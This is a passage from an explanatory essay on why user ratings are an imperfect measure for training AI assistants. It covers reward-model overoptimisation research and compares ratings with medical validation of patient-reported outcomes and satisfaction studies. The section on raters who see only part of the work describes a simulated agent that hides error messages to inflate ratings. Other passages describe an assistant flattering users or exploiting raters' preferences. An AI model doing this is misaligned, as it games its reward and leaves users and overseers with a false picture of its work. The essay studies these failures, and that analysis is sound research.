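In the **regressional** form, choosing the highest ratings also selects for random error that raised them, which is why the top-rated of 16 answers has a rating of 1.77 but a quality of only 0.71. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form to beat because a statistician can correct for it, here by multiplying every rating by 0.4. The correction gives an unbiased forecast of quality but leaves the same answer ranked first.

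**Extremal.** Selecting for high scores leads to answers unlike those on which anyone checked the measure. For example, longer answers may be better when lengths are typical, but a reward model that learned this would keep favoring longer answers well after the extra words stopped helping.

The failure is **causal** when training targets something that accompanies quality without producing it. If careful answers tend to cite sources, users may come to like citations, and training can then add citations without adding care. Drug researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, such as laboratory values that a drug can improve without helping the patient.

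In an **adversarial** failure, someone with other goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes. A company that tunes a model to win leaderboard votes would be a milder case.

The flattery example is extremal if flattery was rare when the developer checked the ratings. It becomes adversarial if a capable assistant works out what its raters like and exploits those preferences.

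### Experiments with simulated raters

Training so hard on a stand-in measure that true quality stalls or falls is called over-optimisation. Researchers had seen it often but had seldom measured it, since that takes a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by letting a large "gold" reward model play the human. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models of various sizes. They then optimized assistants against the proxies and used the gold model to score the results. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed two curves:

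$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here RL is reinforcement learning, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. The best-of-*n* curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the assistant is no better than at the start. The RL curve declines more gently, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The best-of-*n* formula was fitted to data up to *n* = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

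The jointly normal calculation explains the early part of these curves. The highest of *n* ratings grows roughly as √(2·KL), so expected quality rises linearly with *d*, as about 1.4 × *r* × *d*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the later decline mainly to extremal effects. Larger proxy models and more labels reduced this decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

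Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train an assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), when a learned checker selected among candidates, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. With a checker that ran the candidates, the score kept rising, to 0.83, so heavy selection did no harm when the measure was sound.

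Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further a developer can go with more ratings. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Extra ratings therefore help slowly: √log *M* rises by only about 40% as *M* goes from 600 to 300,000. In one set of tests, random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, close to the 37% of pairs that a user and an expert would order differently at a correlation of 0.4. The peak gain still followed nearly the same curve.

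That result is reassuring about noise, but it doesn't address bias. All of these reward-model experiments treat the simulated rater's preferences as the truth, or as the truth plus random error, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its raters' preferences. If the raters overrate flattery, a reward model that matched them perfectly would overrate it too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second source of over-optimisation.

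### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also distort training because they don't see everything that happened, even if they don't favor flattery. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened and rates the expected value under that belief. Training then favors whatever looks best on the evidence the rater sees.

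This example adapts one of theirs, with simpler numbers. An AI agent has to install a graphics driver, and the installation works half the time. A working driver is worth 10 to the user, not trying is worth 0, and a failed installation is worth −5. The user sees only the log, and the agent can switch off error messages, which makes a failure harder to repair and lowers its value to −6.

With normal logging, the user sees either a success or an error, and the average rating is (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, which equals the true value. With error messages off, a failure leaves an empty log, which could also mean that the agent never tried. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes no attempt, rates an empty log at −0.6. The average rating rises to (10 − 0.6)/2 = 4.7, while the true value falls to (10 − 6)/2 = 2. Hiding errors will raise the average rating unless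 users put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent gains by making users overestimate its work. The term describes the effect on users' beliefs and doesn't require intent to deceive.

Suspicious users create a different problem. Suppose another installation always works, leaves no message, and is worth 10 to the user. Adding a long log of every step would lower that to 9, because the user has to read it. Without the log, a user who thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did the job rates the installation 8. With the log, the same user rates it 9. Training then favors the long log, even though it leaves the user worse off. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent makes the result worse for the user in order to prove that it did well.

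They proved that if the best-looking behavior isn't truly best, and the truly best behavior isn't best-looking, then the best-looking behavior must show at least one of the two relative to the truly best behavior. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, complete optimization and a fixed link between what happens and what the rater sees. It doesn't show how large the harm will be.

A more questionable assumption is that the rater's beliefs stay the same as the agent changes. A user who knew that this agent always switches off error messages would read an empty log as a failure and rate it −6. Lang and colleagues show that if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, average ratings would match true value. Real users could learn some of the agent's behavior from experience, but only if they eventually discover the hidden failures.

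A developer could instead build the raters' beliefs into the training method. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behavior, while a method given the raters' beliefs found it in three, once by luck. Those beliefs are hard to know in practice. Even with that knowledge, if two outcomes always look identical to raters, no number of ratings can show which one they would prefer. For instance, a successful installation looks the same whether error messages are on or off.

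### Limits on drift, early stopping and fresh ratings

Developers don't train without limits, and most of these failures need a lot of optimization. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much improvement a correlation guarantees if the trained model stays near its starting point:

$$\Delta Q \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Δ*Q* and Δ*U* are the gains in quality and in rating, in standard deviations. Like KL, the chi-squared divergence χ² measures distance from the starting model, but it penalizes answers that were very rare in that model much more heavily. For best-of-*n* it equals *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1. With bell-shaped ratings and *r* = 0.4, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.09 for the best of two answers and 0.07 for the best of three, but it does not guarantee any gain for the best of four. With *r* = 0.9, it guarantees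 a gain until *n* is a little over 50.

This is a worst case, and the flattery example does far better, with gains that grow until *n* is about 75. But a 0.4 correlation alone does not justify going beyond three answers. A developer who does so is also assuming that very bad answers with very high ratings are rare.

Limits on drift help in simulation. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with no limit, its score from a larger reward model, which served as the true score, fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the best-performing KL limit it rose to 16.8, and with the best chi-squared limit to 16.9. But they chose those limits using the true score, which a developer who has only user ratings cannot do.

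Training under a KL limit may also favor the wrong answers. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its rating. In the flattery example, the best penalty strength gives an average quality of 0.22, with flattery in nearly 6% of answers. Best-of-3 has the same KL divergence, about 0.43, but an average quality of 0.33 and flattery in 0.3% of answers. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the ratings, so a +6 counts for no more than any other top rating, whereas reinforcement learning responds to the rating's size. Capping the ratings would narrow the difference between the two methods.

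Early stopping works if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. Ratings alone can't show the peak because they keep rising after it, but occasional expert reviews can. Fifty reviews at each stage would be enough to detect the fall from 0.81 to −0.16 in the table, but too few to find the best stopping point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

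Another weakness is that the reward model learned from answers unlike the ones it now scores. Fresh ratings address this. If the developer splits training into *k* rounds and collects new ratings before each, the formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, provided that α and β stay constant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea with a simulated rater over four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear. It shrank most when they also kept all the earlier ratings, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round.

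New ratings would fix the flattery example only if the error is in the reward model and not in the users' ratings. If the reward model wrongly predicts that users love flattery, users will rate it lower once training makes it common, and the next reward model will learn from those ratings. If users do rate it +6, new ratings will repeat the mistake in every round. Combining several reward models has the same limitation, because models trained on the same users' ratings will share those users' biases. *RLHS* (2025) addresses one such bias, users' poor predictions of how an answer will turn out for them, by collecting feedback after a simulation of the consequences.

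## How medicine validates patient-reported outcomes

AI developers often have nothing better to check users' judgement against, and doctors have had the same difficulty for decades. No scan or blood test shows how much a patient's back hurts or how tired chemotherapy leaves them, so researchers running drug trials ask the patients. Regulators then have to decide whether the answers are good enough to justify approving a drug.

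A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own report on their health, without interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. *Time is now to consider how we evaluate person-centred care* (Rutherford, Boehnke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these outcomes, such as pain or side effects, from patients' experience of care, such as whether they felt listened to.

Two sets of guidance describe most of the method. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) contains the current rules of COSMIN, an initiative that helps researchers choose health questionnaires. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) describes the evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hopes to see from companies. Neither is law, and the FDA's document contains only recommendations. Mokkink and colleagues updated the COSMIN guideline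 mainly by discussing it among themselves, so its numerical thresholds are conventions.

### Deciding what to ask

FDA wants a company to start by defining the concept of interest and the context of use. The concept of interest is exactly what the score measures. The context of use is which patients will answer, in what kind of trial, and how the score will enter the analysis. "Leg function" is too broad to be a concept of interest because it could cover both how easily patients say they climb stairs at home and how fast they walk in a clinic.

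The concept being measured also determines who should report it. A teenager can rate their own pain, but a one-year-old can't, so a parent has to record visible behavior, such as crying, instead. The FDA discourages parents from answering as if they were the child, because they can't observe the pain itself.

Next, researchers test the wording in cognitive interviews, where people explain how they understand each question and how they arrive at an answer. *The Helping Alliance Questionnaire for Children and Their Caregivers* (Rau, Schmidt and Wager, 2026) reports interviews with four young pain patients and four parents. Within each group, people had trouble with the same words and sentences, which the researchers then replaced or simplified. Eight interviews can reveal confusing wording but are too few to estimate how many other people would misread it.

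Mokkink and colleagues consider this stage, which they call content validity, the most important. The questions have to be relevant, cover everything essential, and be understandable to patients. If there is strong evidence that a questionnaire fails here, reviewers can advise against using it without assessing the statistics. Many questionnaires fail at this stage. One review found 116 questionnaires for measuring quality of life in people with diabetes. Of the 54 written specifically for diabetes, only 27% had sufficient content validity.

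### The numerical tests

COSMIN's main thresholds for the later stages are as follows.

| Property | What researchers check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Patients whose health is stable get similar scores twice | At least 0.70 |
| Internal consistency | Questions on one topic get similar answers | Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70 |
| Criterion validity | Scores match a gold standard, if there is one | Correlation or AUC of at least 0.70 |
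| Construct validity | Results match predictions made in advance | At least 75% of results |
| Responsiveness | Scores change when health changes | At least 75% of results, or AUC of at least 0.70 |
| Measurement error | The scale can detect a change that matters | Smallest detectable change below minimal important change |

For responsiveness, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who improved shows a larger gain in score than one who didn't. Guessing would give 0.50.

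Researchers test reliability by giving the same patients the same questionnaire twice. The FDA recommends waiting long enough that patients are unlikely to remember their first answers, but not so long that their health changes. The Liebowitz scale, a social anxiety questionnaire, has high reliability by this test. *Predictors of Symptomatic Change and Adherence in Internet-Based Cognitive Behaviour Therapy* (El Alaoui, Ljótsson et al., 2015) cites a correlation of 0.83 between scores taken 12 weeks apart.

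Internal consistency is easier to measure because it takes only one sitting, but the FDA warns that it may not be enough on its own. A patient who ticks "agree" for every item gives consistent answers whether or not they are accurate.

### Predictions in place of a gold standard

There is no gold standard for measuring pain, so researchers test a pain questionnaire by checking whether its scores correlate with other measures as expected. They predict how strong each correlation should be before looking at the data. *A COSMIN systematic review of instruments for evaluating health-related quality of life*, which covers a rare swelling disorder, set the expected correlations at 0.40 or above with measures of similar things, 0.10 to 0.40 with measures of related but different things, and below 0.30 with measures of unrelated things. The last two ranges overlap, so a correlation of 0.20 would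 confirm either prediction. COSMIN's 75% rule counts how many predictions came true, so loose predictions make it easier to pass.

An example from the FDA shows why a moderate correlation can support a questionnaire's validity. A company compares patients' reports of how well their legs work in daily life with tests of walking capacity, leg strength and walking speed. It should expect a moderate correlation with each test, because patients live in different surroundings. Someone on the third floor without a lift may walk as fast in the clinic as someone in a bungalow but have much more difficulty at home. A correlation near zero would suggest that the questionnaire has little to do with leg function. But a correlation of 0.95 would also be disappointing, because the company would learn almost nothing from the questionnaire that it couldn't learn from the test.

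The same reasoning applies to a clinician's rating. If patient and clinician differ because each knows something the other doesn't, their ratings should correlate moderately. A moderate correlation supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because bias in the patients' reports could lower the correlation by just as much. To distinguish private knowledge from bias, researchers need further predictions, for example that patients' scores will not follow their mood or how much they like the doctor.

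The expected correlation also depends on who takes part. *Psychometric Validation Study of the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale*, a Brazilian study, compared that scale with another social anxiety questionnaire and reported correlations of 0.67 among 118 people with the disorder, 0.81 among 95 without it and 0.33 among 39 in between. A likely reason for the 0.33 is that people chosen for middling symptoms differ little from one another, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. FDA tells companies to allow for a narrow range, and for noise in both measures, when they interpret a correlation.

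In a known-groups test, researchers compare the scores of patients whose health should clearly differ. *Patient-Centered Diabetes Care Through an Ethical Lens* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the kind of gap they look for. Among 594 adults at clinics in Jeddah, those who rated their health as severe averaged 49.5 out of 100 on a score for functioning and well-being, while those who rated it as stable averaged 64.5, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the score is valid, because the patients supplied both the health rating and the score. The FDA advises against forming the groups by splitting patients at the median of some other score, since the cut-off is arbitrary and the two halves may not differ in any way that a doctor would recognize.

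Even a good known-groups result shows only that a measure can detect a large difference between people. Drug trials need a measure that can detect modest changes within a person, a property called responsiveness. Depression scales can fall short on this. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* (Mofsen, Rodebaugh and colleagues, 2019) describes several cases where six questions on core symptoms separated a drug from placebo better than the full scale did. The full scale added up low mood, anxiety, fatigue and other symptoms, including some that the drug didn't affect or even caused as side effects. But a company has to choose its six questions before seeing the results, because choosing them afterward could make almost any drug look good.

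### The smallest change that matters

A change in score can be too small to detect or too small to care about. For one patient, the smallest detectable change follows from the reliability and the standard deviation (SD) of the scores:

$$\text{SDC} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

The formula includes √2 because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.70, the smallest detectable change is about 15 points. If patients start to notice a benefit at 5 points, the questionnaire meets COSMIN's criterion for reliability but not its criterion for measurement error. It would need a reliability of about 0.97 to meet both.

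A trial compares averages, which have much less random error than a single patient's score. For the mean change of 100 patients, the smallest detectable change falls to 1.5 points. The questionnaire could therefore be too imprecise to show whether one patient has improved but precise enough to compare two drugs.

The 5 points in this example are the minimal important change. Researchers usually estimate it by asking patients at the end of a study whether they feel better, the same or worse, and then measuring how much scores changed among those who felt a little better. One weakness of this method is that it uses one self-report to interpret another. The patients' answers also depend on memory, and those who feel well today tend to say they have improved, whatever their condition was at the start.

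FDA plans to cover meaningful effects in a further guidance document, but this was still a draft, dated April 2023, when Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026) presented *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*.

### How far patients and clinicians agree

Agreement between patients and clinicians ranges from very high to almost none. In El Alaoui and colleagues' data on social anxiety, self-rated and clinician-rated scores correlated at 0.86 among 690 patients. Patients scored themselves slightly higher (70.75) than clinicians did (68.16). One reason the scores agree so closely is that clinicians learn about a patient's fear of parties mainly by asking the patient. Both scores are therefore partly based on the patient's own account, which makes the correlation weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

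Rau and colleagues found the opposite in a German children's hospital. After about three weeks of inpatient treatment for chronic pain, 205 patients and the therapists or doctors in charge of them filled in matching questionnaires. Their ratings of the quality of their relationship had a Kendall's tau of 0.08. Ignoring ties, this means the patients' and clinicians' ratings would put two random cases in the same order 54% of the time. They agreed more on how much the patient had improved, with a tau of 0.25, or about 62% of pairs in the same order. Under joint normality, that tau corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.38.

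Patients rated the whole team, including the nurses, while each professional rated their own relationship with one patient, so the two groups were not rating quite the same thing. But each person's answers on different topics correlated much more strongly than two people's answers on the same topic. Professionals' ratings of the relationship and of the outcome correlated with a tau of 0.66, and patients' with a tau of 0.49. Some of this is probably a halo effect, in which a general good or bad impression affects every answer.

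Rau and colleagues had predicted a moderate correlation between patients and professionals, so by COSMIN's logic this result counts against the questionnaire. Other predictions were correct. Patients who were more satisfied with the outcome tended to report less pain (tau between −0.24 and −0.35), but their ratings of the relationship with staff had no statistically significant link to pain.

Alhazmi's diabetes study suggests a similar gap. Satisfaction with the clinic correlated at only 0.128 with the score for functioning and well-being, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Patients supplied both scores, so the gap is not a disagreement between patients and clinicians. Random error is not the main reason either, because correcting for it using the internal consistency of the two scales raises the correlation only to about 0.15. Many patients gave satisfaction scores near the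 maximum, which limits how strongly those scores can correlate with others, and they answered aloud to a research assistant, which may have made them more polite. But the satisfaction questions covered access, staff and services, and people can be pleased with all of those while coping badly with diabetes.

In depression research, clinicians' ratings have long been the standard. Mofsen and colleagues argue that clinicians can introduce errors, for instance by unconsciously inflating initial depression scores so that people qualify for a trial. They cite an analysis of a large treatment study, STAR\*D, in which patients' scores predicted clinicians' scores more strongly than the reverse. They also cite a meta-analysis of 96 antidepressant trials, in which patients on placebo appeared to improve more when clinicians did the rating.

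In trials of psychotherapy for depression, clinicians' ratings show a larger benefit than patients' own ratings. *Self-reported versus clinician-rated symptoms of depression as outcome measures in psychotherapy research on depression* (Cuijpers, Li and colleagues, 2010) pooled 48 studies that used both and found a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Clinicians may notice improvements that patients overlook, or they may expect therapy to work and rate accordingly, and the difference alone isn't enough to tell which.

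Cancer research offers stronger evidence that patients' reports contain information clinicians miss. In Basch and colleagues' study of chemotherapy patients, patients reported symptoms earlier and more often than clinicians did. The same group then tested whether acting on such reports helps. They randomly assigned 766 people with advanced cancer at one New York hospital to either usual care or regular online reporting of 12 common symptoms, with alerts to nurses when a symptom became severe or got worse. In results published in 2017, median survival was 31.2 months with reporting and 26.0 months with usual care.

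Few validation studies use death as their criterion, which halo effects and politeness can't bias. However, the trial tested a whole system of reports, alerts and nursing care, so it doesn't show that the symptom scores would rank two drugs correctly. A larger trial by the same group, in 52 cancer practices, found no significant difference in survival, although patients who reported symptoms kept their physical function for longer.

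van Trigt, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *How to Define Success in Prolactinoma Treatment*, a review of research on a pituitary tumor, describe patients' and clinicians' reports as complementary. A doctor can rephrase a question that the patient misunderstood and notice a symptom that the patient forgot to mention. Yet none of the 137 studies they reviewed included patient-reported outcomes, while 70 included clinicians' findings. Clinicians' scales need validating too, and *COSMIN systematic review and meta-analysis of the measurement properties* applies the same standards to one that clinicians use to rate symptoms of schizophrenia.

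### Changing standards, memory and expectations

A man rates his energy at 5 out of 10 before chemotherapy. Three months later he has less energy, but he says 5 again because he has learned what real exhaustion feels like. Researchers call this response shift. People may change their standards, as he did, or their priorities, or what they take a word like "health" to mean.

To look for response shift, researchers can ask the man after treatment how he would now rate his energy before it. If he says 8, his energy has fallen by 3 points on his new standard. His answer relies on memory, so it may replace one error with another. Removing response shift is also not always right. If the question is how satisfied he is with his life, learning to value quieter days may be a real improvement. In a randomized trial, response shift distorts the comparison only if one treatment changes patients' standards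 more than the other.

Memory errors also affect answers to ordinary questionnaires. People tend to remember holidays as more pleasant than they were, and someone who feels low today is likely to remember the past week as worse than it was. The FDA therefore recommends a clearly stated recall period that is short enough to limit these errors but doesn't exhaust patients with constant questions. A company can compare answers about the past 14 days with answers about the past 7, or average a week of daily reports. Mofsen and colleagues favor brief, frequent questions by smartphone. They compare this approach to a heart-drug trial in which 24-hour monitoring detected a fall in blood pressure that measurements at the doctor's office had missed.

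Expectations may be the most serious problem, because they can differ between the two groups in a trial. A patient who knows they are taking the new drug may hope to feel better and report that they do. The FDA prefers a double-masked trial, where neither patients nor staff know who gets which treatment. If that isn't feasible, the company should provide evidence that expectations won't unduly affect the result.

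*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) estimated how much patients' reports change when they know which treatment they are getting, using 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded or unblinded conditions. Unblinded patients reported benefits that were 0.56 standard deviations larger on average. Ten of the trials tested acupuncture, and the difference was much smaller in the other two, so the figure may not apply to pills. In acupuncture, expectation alone can produce a bigger effect than many useful drugs do.

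### Surrogate endpoints

Even an accurate report of how someone feels today may not show whether a treatment helps in the long run. Drug researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. But in trial results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

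The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter test in 1989. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. In addition, once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Here *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. The heart drugs violate this condition because a patient with few extra heartbeats was in more danger if a drug had suppressed them.

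Version B of the assistant, which gained three points by praising its users, fails in the same way. Of 100 answers from version A, 80 get a thumbs-up, all because the answer helped. Of 100 answers from version B, 82 get a thumbs-up, 79 because the answer helped and three because of the praise. A thumbs-up therefore reflects a helpful answer every time for A and 96% of the time for B.

The Prentice criterion is hard to confirm because researchers would have to show that no difference at all remains between the treatments. Many now measure two associations instead. At the patient level, they test whether people with better surrogate results have better outcomes. At the trial level, they test whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, which requires comparing many trials.

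A measure that strongly predicts how individual patients fare can still be a poor guide to which treatment works better. *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 trials with nearly 12,000 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no invasive cancer left at surgery had about half the later risk of relapse or death. But a treatment's effect on how many patients reached that state explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death, though with so few trials the true figure could be as high as 25%. Similarly, a rating that tracks quality across single answers may rank two assistants wrongly.

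### A thumbs-up on the same checklist

The first item on the checklist is the concept of interest, which a thumbs button lacks. Users may press it because the answer was correct, quick, kind or funny. A developer could replace the button with a narrower question, such as "Did this solve your problem?" The developer would also have to state the context of use, such as comparing two releases or training on the result.

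A researcher could test the wording with little effort by going through twenty users' recent ratings with them and asking what each one meant. If half of the thumbs-downs turned out to be complaints about slow loading, that finding would be more useful than any statistical correction. COSMIN treats every version of a questionnaire as a separate instrument, so researchers would need to repeat the check after changing the thumb to a heart or moving it to another part of the screen.

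A single user's rating would probably fail on reliability, because the 0.5 assumed earlier is well below COSMIN's minimum of 0.70. The average over thousands of users would pass easily. To measure reliability, the developer could show users the same answers two weeks later and check whether their ratings change, though by then the original problem may no longer matter to them.

Developers could adopt the practice of making advance predictions almost unchanged. For medical questions, they might predict a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 between users' and doctors' ratings. For programming questions, they should expect a stronger correlation between thumbs ratings and whether the code ran. The most informative predictions would be about what should not affect ratings. For example, if two answers are equally helpful, the one with more praise or bullet points should not get more thumbs-ups.

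The same idea suggests a known-groups test in which the developer removes a necessary step from some answers and adds compliments to others. Ratings should fall for the first group and stay level for the second. Some errors have to be harder to spot than others, because a measure that detects only blank or garbled replies would be of little use for choosing between two good models. To test responsiveness, the developer could fix a known fault for a random half of the affected users and see whether their ratings rise.

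There is no agreed minimal important change for thumbs-up ratings. With 100,000 ratings for each version, a rise from 80% to 80.5% thumbs-up is statistically significant, but the developer can't infer from it whether users are noticeably better off. The developer could ask a sample of users a week later whether the assistant had served them better than before, and find out what rise in thumbs-up ratings goes with "a little better". As in medicine, this would be circular, because it checks one self-report against another.

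Thumbs ratings rely little on recall, since users press the button within seconds or minutes, but users rate the answer before they have tried the advice. Users' standards also rise as assistants improve, so a developer should compare versions running at the same time, not this month's ratings with last year's. A/B tests reduce part of the effect of expectations by not telling users which version they have, although a new personality can reveal it. FDA also expects a company to say in advance how it will handle missing answers and to find out why they are missing. That may be the hardest item to satisfy with thumbs ratings, because users are free to ignore the button.

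Testing whether thumbs ratings are a good surrogate would require many comparisons. Suppose a developer had run 40 A/B tests and followed up a sample of users in each to see whether their problems stayed solved. The developer could then plot the difference in thumbs ratings against the difference in later outcomes. If versions with larger gains in ratings also solved more problems, the developer would have some grounds for trusting the ratings in the next A/B test, provided the new version differed from its predecessor in the same sorts of ways as the earlier ones.

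## Patients' and students' ratings against measured quality

A developer would need a long time to collect 40 A/B tests with follow-ups, but hospitals and universities have gathered satisfaction ratings for decades. Researchers have compared many of these ratings with medical records, deaths and exam results. Like an assistant's users, patients and students rate someone who usually knows more about the subject than they do.

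### Ratings and medical records

Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, asked vulnerable patients aged 65 or over in two US managed care organizations to rate their health care overall. The researchers then used medical records and interviews to score that care on 207 quality indicators for 22 conditions. Patients gave an average rating of 9 out of 10 but had received recommended care only 55% of the time (RAND, 2006).

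Both figures can be true, since prompt, kind care can still leave out a test. More importantly, patients who got better technical care did not give significantly higher ratings, while patients whose doctors communicated well did. The main weakness is the sample of 236 patients, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.18, so the study could easily miss a weaker one.

*Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* compared clients' and staff's opinions of clinics in Ghana with measures of the clinics' technical quality. Staff opinions correlated with technical quality at 0.46 and clients' opinions at −0.10. Staff know whether a clinic follows its procedures, and clients mostly can't see this. Because many clients rated the same clinics, the study has less information about differences between clinics than you'd expect from the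 number of clients.

More specific questions might produce ratings that track quality more closely. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared patients' reports with an audit of the British health service organizations that treated them. Audited quality had a correlation of 0.33 with patients' ratings of their own outcomes and 0.21 with their satisfaction, though the correlation with satisfaction was not statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, the study covered only about 60 organizations, too few to be confident that one question tracked quality better than the other.

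Reviews of many studies give a more favorable picture. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, covered 55 studies and found mostly positive links between patients' experience and the safety and effectiveness of their care. They counted 429 positive associations, 127 null results and few negative associations. Results for technical quality were mixed. However, the count treats weak and strong associations equally, and studies that find a link are more likely to be published.

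Some of the positive links also connect one self-report with another. *Patients Satisfied with Care Report Better Quality of Life and Self-Rated Health* (Baumbach, Frese and colleagues, 2023) is an example, based on 4,925 patients at a German hospital. Each extra point of satisfaction with doctors (on a 0–9 scale) was associated with 0.16 points higher self-rated health (on a 1–5 scale). Good care may have improved patients' health, or patients who felt better may have rated their doctors more generously. Only about 10% of patients responded, and answering on tablets attached to their hospital beds may have made them more polite about the staff.

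King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, updated the evidence on safety with 30 studies, all of hospital or specialist care. Seven found consistent positive links between patient experience and safety, six found none and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience went with better safety. King and colleagues work for a charity that provides patient surveys, but they rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

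Some of the clearer links between ratings and measured quality involve harm that patients could notice. Patients who had an adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings, and those who had complications after hip, knee or hernia operations reported worse experiences. But four studies of safety indicators found no link, so ratings don't always reflect problems that patients can see.

Users of AI assistants are also more likely to notice code that crashes than a missing warning about a drug interaction. Their overall ratings of medical advice are more likely to reflect how clearly and kindly the assistant explained it than how good the advice was, as with the patients in Chang's study.

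### Satisfaction and the risk of death

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their health care and answered four questions about how well their doctors communicated. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher health care costs than the least satisfied quarter. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied quarter also had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 53%. The researchers adjusted these figures for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

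One explanation is that doctors please patients by ordering unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which harm them. Another is confounding, because seriously ill people see their doctors more often, may appreciate them more, and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues tested this by leaving out people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. The extra risk rose to 44%, although it should have shrunk if those people accounted for it. But the eight chronic diseases they counted did not include cancer, and their other adjustments may not fully account for it.

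In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) avoided most of this confounding by taking ratings and treatment data from largely different patients of the same clinicians. They studied 100,743 primary care clinicians who treated people on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for those over 65. For each clinician, they estimated how often patients received eight services that usually bring no benefit, such as prostate cancer tests for men aged 75 or over.

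If unneeded care made patients more satisfied, the clinicians whose patients received the most should have had the best ratings. Sanghavi and colleagues divided the clinicians into ten groups by the amount of such care, and average ratings differed by at most 0.058 points on a 10-point scale, except on waiting times. There, the clinicians whose patients received the most unneeded care scored 0.448 points worse than those whose patients received the least. The study didn't look at deaths, so it doesn't refute the mortality result. It does weaken the explanation that unneeded care makes patients happy, although the clinicians' patients may have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

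Fenton and colleagues compared satisfied patients with dissatisfied ones, whereas Sanghavi and colleagues compared clinicians, which is closer to comparing two versions of an assistant. A developer might well find that its most grateful users have the worst outcomes, because people in a crisis turn to the assistant more. An A/B test removes this kind of confounding by assigning users at random, so the mortality result is not good evidence that A/B tests give misleading results.

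### Refusing what people ask for

Patients may never have asked for many of the services that Sanghavi and colleagues counted. Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) instead examined patients' requests in 1,319 visits to family doctors in California. When a doctor refused a referral or a new medicine other than a painkiller, the patient's satisfaction was about 20 percentile points lower than when the doctor agreed. For painkillers and laboratory tests, the difference was about 10 points. However, doctors did not refuse at random, and some patients may have been harder to please whatever the doctor did.

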